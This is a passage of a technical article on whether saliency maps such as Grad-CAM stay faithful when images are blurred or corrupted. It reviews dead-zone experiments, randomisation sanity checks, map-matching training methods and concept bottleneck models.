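Blur in a sharp region would increase from 0 to 10 and remove most of the fine detail, but here it increases from 16 to 18.9 and removes very little. The deletion curve therefore stays almost flat, so even a perfect map seems unfaithful. Insertion starts from an image nearly the same as the finished one, so confidence starts close to its final value and every ranking gets about the same score.

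Other replacements can fail in similar ways. A black patch stands out in fog but is barely visible in a photograph taken at night. In a noisy scan, a patch filled from its neighbours may be smoother than its surroundings, unless the filling adds noise of the same strength. A change in the deletion score from clean to corrupted images can therefore come from the map, the network's confidence or how well the replacement blends in. Repeating the test with several replacements would show whether the result depends on the choice of replacement.

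## Clean-image maps that mark regions the model cannot see

Comparing a corrupted image's map with the clean one is simpler than a deletion test because it requires no replacement values. But it assumes the clean map is correct, which usually can't be checked because nobody knows which parts of a photograph a network used. Taimeskhanov and colleagues addressed this problem by building a network for which part of the answer is certain.

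### A strip that cannot affect the label

The researchers started with VGG-16 and removed its final pooling step, so the last feature maps kept their 14 by 14 grid. The next layer normally has a weight for every cell of every feature map, but they fixed the weights for the bottom nine rows at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows could affect the label.

Each cell responds to an area of the image much larger than the patch beneath it, so those five rows still depend on the upper three quarters of the image. The bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24 percent of the image, cannot influence the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this strip the dead zone. The network still classified images reasonably well, with 66.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet compared with 71.5 percent for the same design without the restriction.

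They then made two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the dead zone. For one set, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. For the other, they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on top of another. They made a map for the network's predicted label and calculated

μ = √(sum of squared values in the dead zone) / √(sum of squared values in the whole map)

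A correct map scores 0, and a map with the same value everywhere scores √0.24 = 0.49. The table adds two methods. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the network's output when only the area that map highlights stays visible, and Opti-CAM searches for the weights that maximize this output.

| Method | μ, joined photographs | μ, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |
| Score-CAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
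| Ablation-CAM | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.238 | 0.228 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.327 | 0.320 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |

A map with Grad-CAM's average of 0.227 has only about 5 percent of its squared intensity in the dead zone, so these numbers are not shares of the heat. Because the dead zone is small, the map is still about 40 percent as intense there as in the rest of the image. Eigen-CAM did worse than a uniform map. It uses only the feature maps, so its calculation doesn't reflect that later layers ignore the bottom rows.

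The images were close to a worst case, because the dead zone always contained an animal of the predicted kind. A strip of plain grass would probably have been highlighted less. The problem also occurs in other networks. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged four photographs in a grid and processed each separately, so that none could affect the class score of another. They put the same class in two opposite corners and tested versions of VGG and ResNet. Some methods still highlighted a photograph that had no connection to the score.

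### One weight for a whole feature map

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau explain in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* that CAM maps can mark regions the model cannot see because most CAM methods apply a single weight across each feature map, even if later layers treat its cells differently.

The imaginary fish photograph shows how this happens. Suppose a second network has the same two feature maps but doesn't use the bottom row. Its "fish" weights for scales are 2 in the top two cells and 0 in the bottom two, so Grad-CAM averages them to 1. Its weights for skin are 1 in the top two cells and 0 in the bottom two, which average to 0.5.

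| Cell | Grad-CAM, clean | Actual contribution, clean | Grad-CAM, blurred | Actual contribution, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (face) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Top right (fish's body) | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom left (hands) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right (tail) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the clean photograph, Grad-CAM gives the hands three times as much heat as the face, although the face contributes to the score and the hands can't. Every Grad-CAM value is exactly half its value for the original network, so the two networks' heatmaps are identical after the usual rescaling. A user could not tell from them that half the picture has no effect on one network's score.

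Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, but they fail too because they also give each feature map one weight. HiResCAM keeps the cells separate and scores 0, but its maps are blank over the bottom 61 percent of the image, although only 24 percent is dead. HiResCAM places each cell's contribution on the patch directly beneath it, while the cell responds to a larger area. Other CAM methods enlarge their grids in the same way, so even a map with the right value in every cell can mark the wrong pixels.

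Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, in a simple network with random weights, Grad-CAM gives unseen regions a positive value on average wherever the image isn't blank. This is weaker evidence than the trained network provides, because with random weights a cell's value is as likely to be negative as positive, and ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the average has to be above zero.

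The averaging fault doesn't arise in networks like ResNet and Inception v3, which normally weight all the cells of a feature map equally. Zhang and colleagues mainly used Inception v3 in their blur experiments, so the dead-zone experiment isn't evidence that their clean maps were wrong. The experiment is more relevant to VGG-16, which had the lowest clean-map agreement of the four networks they compared.

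### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) described a simpler check years before the dead-zone experiment. The researchers reasoned that if a map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced the weights of an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

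Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, so they passed. Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had shown to online workers when asking which network seemed more reliable, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a network.

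Grad-CAM's passing result depended partly on which measure was used. By structural similarity, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a picture contains only one object, even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, so its map can match the trained network's when the method is sound. They instead trained a network on pairs of pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one picture determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. It highlighted both pictures for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

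*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a map of random numbers also gets an excellent score on the test, because two such maps have nothing in common. But a faithful map should keep some of its structure while only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a plain stretch of water, no later layer can use it, so that area of the map should stay dark.

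Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation beat three gradient-based methods in a test that covered parts of the image with blurred patches. Tětková and Hansen blacked out pixels instead and found that Guided Backpropagation did poorly, so its faithfulness is still disputed.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and the faulty maps in the dead-zone experiment also depend on them. In the fish example, randomising the top-row weights would change Grad-CAM's values for the hands, which would count in the method's favour even though the correct value is zero both before and after. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting explanations, still includes a randomisation check, but adds separate measures of faithfulness and stability.

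### Similar maps for different labels

A map can also depend on the weights but hardly at all on the label. Williamson and colleagues compared maps for the top and runner-up labels. DenseNet-201 was the only network where Grad-CAM's maps for the two labels clearly overlapped by less than half, and that result depended on the layer. When they took the maps from the normalisation layer just before the output, instead of the last convolutional layer, the p-value was 1 for Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM. They tested for an overlap below half, so a p-value of 1 means that the overlap was clearly above half.

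Williamson and colleagues think the last convolutional layer gave more distinct saliency maps because its activity is sparse. For most classes, fewer than 20 of its feature maps are active, compared with several hundred in other networks. But this layer produces only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that DenseNet-201 passes to its output, so a saliency map made from it leaves out most of the evidence behind the score. The layer that includes all of the evidence gave overlapping saliency maps.

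The highlighted pixels did affect the networks' predictions. Removing the 5 percent of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered confidence by 11 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the network. Overlapping maps can therefore be faithful, but they make *high* agreement with the clean map hard to interpret. If noise changes a network's prediction from "tiger shark" to "great white shark", the new map may closely match the clean one even though the label is now wrong.

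### Methods that disagree about one image

Using a clean map as the standard also requires choosing a method to produce it. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 position paper, Somani and Prasad applied nine methods to the same ResNet-50. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME (the area both highlight divided by the area at least one highlights) was often below 0.4. For two regions of equal size, an overlap of 0.4 means that 57 percent of each region lies within the other, so the methods partly agree about where the evidence is.

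Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods explain different parts of a network. Rao and colleagues note that Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part, while pixel-level methods explain the whole network. When they applied the methods at the same layer, some apparent differences in quality almost disappeared.

Somani and Prasad treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability, not proof that a map is right. This caution is justified, since seven of the eight methods in the dead-zone experiment highlighted a region that the network couldn't use. Somani and Prasad also combined several maps into one, which raised the overlap with outlined objects on Pascal VOC from 0.71 for the best single method to 0.78. The combined map is better for their aim of finding whole objects, but it could show less accurately what the network used.

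### What a low correlation leaves open

The two fish networks produce the same heatmaps, so both have a clean-map agreement of 0.26 after blur. In the original network, the hot spot moved to the hands because the evidence shifted. In the network that ignores the bottom row, the evidence hardly moved, with a correlation of 0.92 between the actual contributions before and after blur, but the hot spot still moved to a region that cannot affect the score.

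A low correlation therefore shows that something in the calculation changed, but not which map was right. Either map may be wrong, both may be wrong (as in the second fish network), or both may be right about different evidence. A high correlation doesn't rule out errors either, because two maps can share the same fault. Faults in the clean maps matter even more when researchers train a network to reproduce those maps, because the training would copy the faults.

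### Checking the clean map first

Arguably, a clean map is still a good reference if people or deletion tests have checked it. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for their user studies by choosing photographs whose clean maps suited the labels.

People are not well placed to do this check. Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet-34 so that HiResCAM gave the exact contributions to the class score and Grad-CAM didn't. They showed 42 online workers 250 pairs of maps, with five workers judging each pair. For 18 of the 20 kinds of object, the workers more often said Grad-CAM's map focused more on the object. They weren't asked which map was more faithful, but participants in the camera experiments judged maps by much the same standard. People who choose a reference this way would often pick the less faithful map. Draelos and Carin add that nobody would need explanation methods if people could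 outline the regions a network uses.

Deletion tests are better suited to the job because they measure the network's response. In the dead-zone experiment, covering only the strip would have exposed the fault, because the output would have stayed the same with any replacement value. But a score for the whole deletion curve can miss such a fault. For the second fish network, the faulty Grad-CAM ranking gets a deletion score of 0.39, while the ranking by actual contributions gets 0.50 (lower is better). The face counts more towards "dog" than "fish", so removing it early raises the probability of "fish". Grad-CAM wrongly ranks the hands and tail ahead of the face, which delays that rise. A reference map therefore needs tests of the regions in doubt as well as a good overall score.

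Even if a clean image's map passes every test, those tests cover only the clean image, and blur can change what the network uses. To find out whether the blurred image's map is faithful, researchers have to test it on the blurred image, and then they no longer need the clean map as the standard.

The clean map is useful as a baseline for detecting change. In networks like ResNet, the Grad-CAM values before ReLU give each cell's exact contribution to the class score, for both clean and corrupted images. A low correlation between the two sets of values therefore means that the contributions changed. A camera maker could use this to find the level of blur at which a network starts to rely on different evidence, then run separate tests to see whether the new evidence is less reliable.

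## Training a network to keep its clean-image map

In *Debiased-CAM*, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the clean image's saliency map from a blurred photograph. The network also labelled blurred photographs more accurately, which suggests that the training changed more than the maps. But a network can produce the expected map without using the evidence the map marks, and accuracy alone can't rule this out.

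### Turning the map into an output

The repair uses two networks and works like this:

1. The first network learns to label sharp photographs. Its Grad-CAM map for the correct label of each photograph becomes the target.
2. The researchers blur each photograph by a known amount.
3. The second network receives the blurred photograph and produces a label, a Grad-CAM map and an estimate of how strong the blur is.
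4. Training adjusts the second network's weights to reduce the errors in all three outputs.

The total error, called the loss, is

L = L_label + ω_M · L_map + ω_b · L_level

L_label gets smaller as the probability of the correct label rises. L_map is the mean squared difference between the second network's map and the target, and L_level is the squared error in the estimated blur. The factors ω_M and ω_b are the weights on L_map and L_level.

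In the imaginary fish photograph, the network still gives "fish" a probability of 88 percent after blur, so the label loss is only −ln 0.88 = 0.13. But the value for the fish's body has fallen from 8 to 2 while the other three cells have stayed the same, so the map loss is 6² / 4 = 9. Training on labels alone would change the network little, because it already gets the label right. Adding the map loss trains the network to restore the missing 6 points as well.

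Grad-CAM maps are normally computed after training, so training can't affect them directly. Zhang and colleagues made the calculation part of the network by adding three layers with no weights of their own. The first computes the gradients of the label's probability, the second averages them, and the third uses the averages as weights to sum the feature maps. Training can then trace an error in any cell of the map back to the network's weights, which means taking the gradient of a gradient. The network must also be given the label to explain, which is the correct label during training and the user's choice afterwards.

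The researchers also tried adding the map loss so that no gradient from it reached the weights. They report that this version still improved both the predictions and the maps, though by less. Without a gradient, the loss shouldn't change the weights at all, so the reason for the improvement is unclear from the paper.

Only training requires the sharp photographs. A company could therefore train on private sharp photographs and sell a camera whose network receives only blurred ones.

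### Better predictions as well as better maps

On the wearable-camera pictures, the ordinary network's task performance fell steeply as blur increased, while the repaired network's fell only slightly. The repaired network's agreement with the clean-image map was up to 229 percent higher than the ordinary network's, while fine-tuning raised agreement by at most 44 percent. At its best, the repaired network's agreement was therefore more than twice the fine-tuned network's.

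On photographs of objects, the repair improved task performance by up to 2.33 times as much as fine-tuning did, and agreement by up to 6.03 times as much. Captions improved too, although the maps were still poor. On tinted pictures, where fine-tuning had lowered agreement, the repair raised both agreement and task performance. The same pattern held for all four network designs tested on the wearable-camera pictures.

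The gains in agreement are unsurprising, because the researchers trained the network on nearly what they measured. The gains in prediction are more informative, because the fine-tuned network had the same blurred pictures and labels, so the difference must come from the extra losses. The blur estimate can't explain it, since networks trained at one blur level without that estimate did slightly better on objects than the version with it.

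### AR2

In *AR2*, a 2025 paper from a different group, Zhang and colleagues match maps mainly to improve accuracy. They start with two copies of a trained network and freeze one as the reference. The other copy alternates between two kinds of training:

- In the refinement stage, it receives the clean and corrupted versions of an image, and its class activation maps for both have to match the reference's map for the clean one. Only the convolutional layers change.
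- In the fine-tuning stage, it learns the correct labels for both versions in the ordinary way.

The refinement loss is

L = Σ_c [ D(M_c(clean), R_c) + α · D(M_c(corrupted), R_c) ]

Here M_c is the changing network's map for class c, R_c is the reference's clean map for that class, and D is the mean squared difference. The sum covers the top few classes for either version of the image. Matching the changing network's two maps directly to each other worked less well, perhaps because the clean map was then free to change.

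The table gives the mean error over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage of a baseline network's error. Lower values are better. AugMix is a competing method that trains networks on random mixtures of image alterations.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.2 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Fine-tuning stage only | 82.0 | 69.2 | not reported |
| AugMix | 42.5 | 61.4 | 64.1 |
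| AR2 | 30.4 | 48.7 | 54.0 |

AR2 reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. On ImageNet, the clean error rose from 23.9 percent to at most 24.5 percent. The comparison with AugMix favours AR2, because AR2 trains a separate network for each of the 15 corruptions and tests it on that same corruption, whereas AugMix uses one network for all 15. For defocus blur on ImageNet, AR2 lowered the error only from the ordinary network's 74.9 to 71.5, compared with 63.4 for AugMix.

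The comparison with fine-tuning is more relevant here, but the fine-tuned network did suspiciously badly. Training on images with Gaussian noise lowered its CIFAR-10 error on that noise from 186 to only 166, while AR2 reached 37. A better fine-tuned network might have come much closer to AR2.

Even if the refinement stage caused the improvement, the improvement may not depend on where the evidence is located. In these ResNets, the cells of a class activation map add up to the class score. A network that matches the clean map cell by cell for the top classes therefore also matches the clean scores for those classes, which teaches it to give the corrupted image the clean image's label. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have trained another network to match only the scores. They show only eight examples of the repaired maps and don't measure how closely the maps agree.

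### Smoother networks and more trust

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, aimed to stop small changes in an image from causing large changes in pixel-level gradient maps. They used adversarial training rather than a target map. In adversarial training, the network learns from images altered by the most harmful small perturbation an algorithm can find. They also inserted a block near the start of the network that slightly blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred versions and adds the result to the originals. They didn't test CAM methods.

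Their argument starts from a one-layer network whose score is H(w · x), where x is the image, w the weights and H a smooth function. The gradient map is H′(w · x) · w, so for two similar images

change in map ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · change in image

A network with less curvature (a smaller H″) therefore has steadier maps. But every map in this model is the same pattern w multiplied by a number, so only its strength can change, and the model can't account for a hot spot that moves from a fish to a man.

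In the experiments, both changes to training made the maps more similar under Gaussian noise, on images that kept their label. Smoothing had less effect on another measure, the change in a map divided by the change in the network's scores. Adversarial training worsened this measure and smoothing partly reversed that, but the ordinary network still did best in all six main comparisons.

Bhusal and colleagues then showed maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The images came from CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing pictures. The students didn't know which network had produced each map.

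| | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| "Sufficient information" (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the model's classification" (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Trust rose by more than a point even though the networks made about twice as many errors on ordinary images. The extra trust would be reasonable for someone who expected adversarial attacks, but the students could judge only from the maps. They praised the smoothed maps for being clear and matching the object.

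The researchers also measured faithfulness with ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps from nearby pixels. With both changes, the score for plain gradient maps on ImageNette rose from 0.13 to 0.19, but the score for Integrated Gradients on clothing fell from 0.32 to 0.28. As with other removal tests, differences in the networks' confidence could distort this comparison.

### The right map for the wrong reason

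A network trained to produce the expected map may learn to produce it without relying on the evidence it marks. Suppose that training has moved the hot spot in the blurred fish photograph back to the fish. Here are three ways this could have happened:

- Shared evidence: a new feature map responds to the fish's body, but it adds 6 points to both "fish" and "dog".
- Moved evidence: the network still detects the skin of the man's hands, but records it in the cell for the fish's body, which also responds to the area around its own patch.
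- Recovered evidence: the network learns to detect scales through the blur, so their activation returns from 1 to 4.

| | Before training | Shared evidence | Moved evidence | Recovered evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fish's body | 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Hands | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tail | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation with the clean map | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Scores for "fish" and "dog" | 8 and 6 | 14 and 12 | 8 and 6 | 14 and 3 |
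| Probability of "fish" | 88% | 88% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| Fall in the lead of "fish" when the fish's body is covered | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Shared and recovered evidence give exactly the same map, but only recovered evidence makes the network rely more on the fish.

Maps and decisions can similarly vary separately in real networks. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned networks so that their maps changed radically while accuracy stayed about the same. The effect carried over to other map methods, so a second kind of heatmap wouldn't necessarily expose the manipulation. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, attribute part of the weakness to maps that explain one class score, even though the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

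Those researchers set out to produce misleading maps, which was not the aim of *Debiased-CAM*, but both approaches put a map term in the training loss. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that someone could retrain explanations "to make an unfair model appear fair". They mention the classifier that recognised nurses by their faces. Their method might teach such a network to rely less on faces, but someone could also use it to move the heatmap to a stethoscope without removing the bias.

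### Does better prediction answer the objection?

Grad-CAM computes the repaired maps from the same activations and weights that produce the label, so they aren't just pictures added on top. But this doesn't show that they can be trusted, because the same is true of the maps from the networks with shared and moved evidence, and from the network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built, whose maps marked a strip that it couldn't see. *Debiased-CAM* uses the gradient of the probability, in which evidence that counts equally for every label cancels out. That rules out shared evidence but not moved evidence.

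A better defence is that the repaired network predicted more accurately. Shared or moved evidence leaves the probability of "fish" at 88 percent, and only recovered evidence raises it. The repaired network must therefore have extracted more from the blurred pictures than the fine-tuned network did, and the marked region is a natural place to look for what it found.

But a map loss can improve accuracy without correcting the map, perhaps by discouraging the network from memorising its training pictures. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks with masks that marked the features experts considered important. The networks did better on data that differed from the training set, but this improvement did not correspond strongly to how far the maps had moved towards the marked features. A useful control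 for *Debiased-CAM* would be to train another network on deliberately wrong targets, such as mirror images of the clean maps. If its accuracy rose as much, the location of the hot spot would not explain the improvement.

### The test that would decide

The last row of the fish table gives a more direct test. Researchers would cover the object in each blurred photograph and measure how far the correct label's lead falls in both the repaired network and the fine-tuned one. They would also cover regions of the same size elsewhere, including the region the ordinary network's map marked, and repeat the test with several replacement values. If the repair recovers evidence from the object, covering the object should reduce the correct label's lead more in the repaired network than in the fine-tuned one.

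Nobody appears to have published a removal test for a network trained to keep its clean-image maps on corrupted photographs. Neither *Debiased-CAM* nor *AR2* reports one.

The closest study is *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026). Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell three types of brain tumour apart in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They added a loss that rewards consistent Grad-CAM maps. The map of a cropped or flipped scan should resemble the original map cropped or flipped in the same way, and differ from the maps of other scans. The network never received radiologists' outlines of the tumours.

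| | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hottest pixel on the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps fell on the tumour more often, but the three faithfulness scores disagreed. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation is not evidence of better faithfulness. The insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, as they would if the retrained network were simply more confident throughout. The differences are also smaller than the variation between groups of patients, and the researchers trained with only one random seed, so the study doesn't show that the maps stayed equally unfaithful.

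The objection is more plausible for this collection because earlier work showed that a program can predict the tumour type from parts of the scan outside the tumour. Different types tend to come with different slices and anatomy. A network could therefore rely on these cues and still produce very consistent maps. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was above 94 percent with both kinds of training, but the map's hottest pixel was on the tumour in under 13 percent of scans.

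*CAMAL* (2026), by contrast, gives some evidence that training a map can go together with greater reliance on the marked region. It trains a network's attention to match outlines of the objects in its pictures. Removing the most attended pixels lowered the network's confidence faster than in the comparison networks, and restoring them raised it faster, with a 35.3 percent larger area under the insertion curve. But object outlines are a different target from another network's clean maps, which can include that network's shortcuts. A more confident network would also have a larger insertion area.

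### Explaining by named concepts

Concept bottleneck models avoid part of this problem because they compute the label directly from scores for named concepts. Anyone can check how much each concept contributed to the label, and there is no heatmap to retrain. Corruption may still change the concept scores.

In November 2026, *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* tested three such models. All of them use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to turn an image into a list of numbers, then compare that list with thousands of concepts on ImageNet. One model takes its concepts from crops of training photographs and the other two take theirs from phrases. The researchers froze the models and applied ten corruptions, including noise, fog and dead pixels. These are the ranges across the three models at the highest severity:

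| | ImageNet | CUB (bird species) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 70–75% | 75–78% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 27–35% | 16–29% |
| Images whose top concept changed | 82–91% | 89–100% |
| Rank correlation between clean and corrupted concept scores | 0.41–0.48 | 0.20–0.49 |

Many of these changes accompanied a wrong label, where a different explanation is expected, but wrong labels can't account for all of them. In the model with the fewest changes on ImageNet, the top concept stayed the same in 18 percent of images, while 32 percent had the correct label. Even if every unchanged image was correctly labelled, at least 14 percent of images had the correct label but a new top concept. By the same calculation, at least half of the correctly labelled images had a new top concept in the other two models.

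A new top concept can matter less than it seems, because a list of thousands of concepts is likely to include near-duplicates, and swapping one for another would barely change the explanation. But the top five concepts also changed heavily, and on ImageNet, fewer than two of the original five remained on average.

CLIP's image embeddings changed less, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72 between the clean and corrupted versions, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Part of the reordering comes from how the models scale the concept scores. For a photograph of a cockatoo, deleting random pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. Because the model divides by the concept's usual spread, 0.00003, the standardised score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the label changed to "American egret".

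As a partial remedy, the researchers measured how far corruption moved each concept's score, dropped the least stable concepts and retrained the final step on clean images. This raised accuracy on moderately corrupted images by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB. Random selections of the same size never helped. In the model that uses crops, the stable concepts were mostly large, sharp pictures of whole objects, and the unstable ones were thin slivers.

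The researchers didn't test whether the concepts faithfully describe what CLIP detected. A concept that gets the same score for every picture would count as perfectly stable, just as a heatmap that never changes would. The gain over random selections suggests that the scores of most concepts they kept did vary between pictures. For one model on CUB, they also divided each concept's shift by its usual spread, which stops a concept from ranking well just because its score hardly varies.
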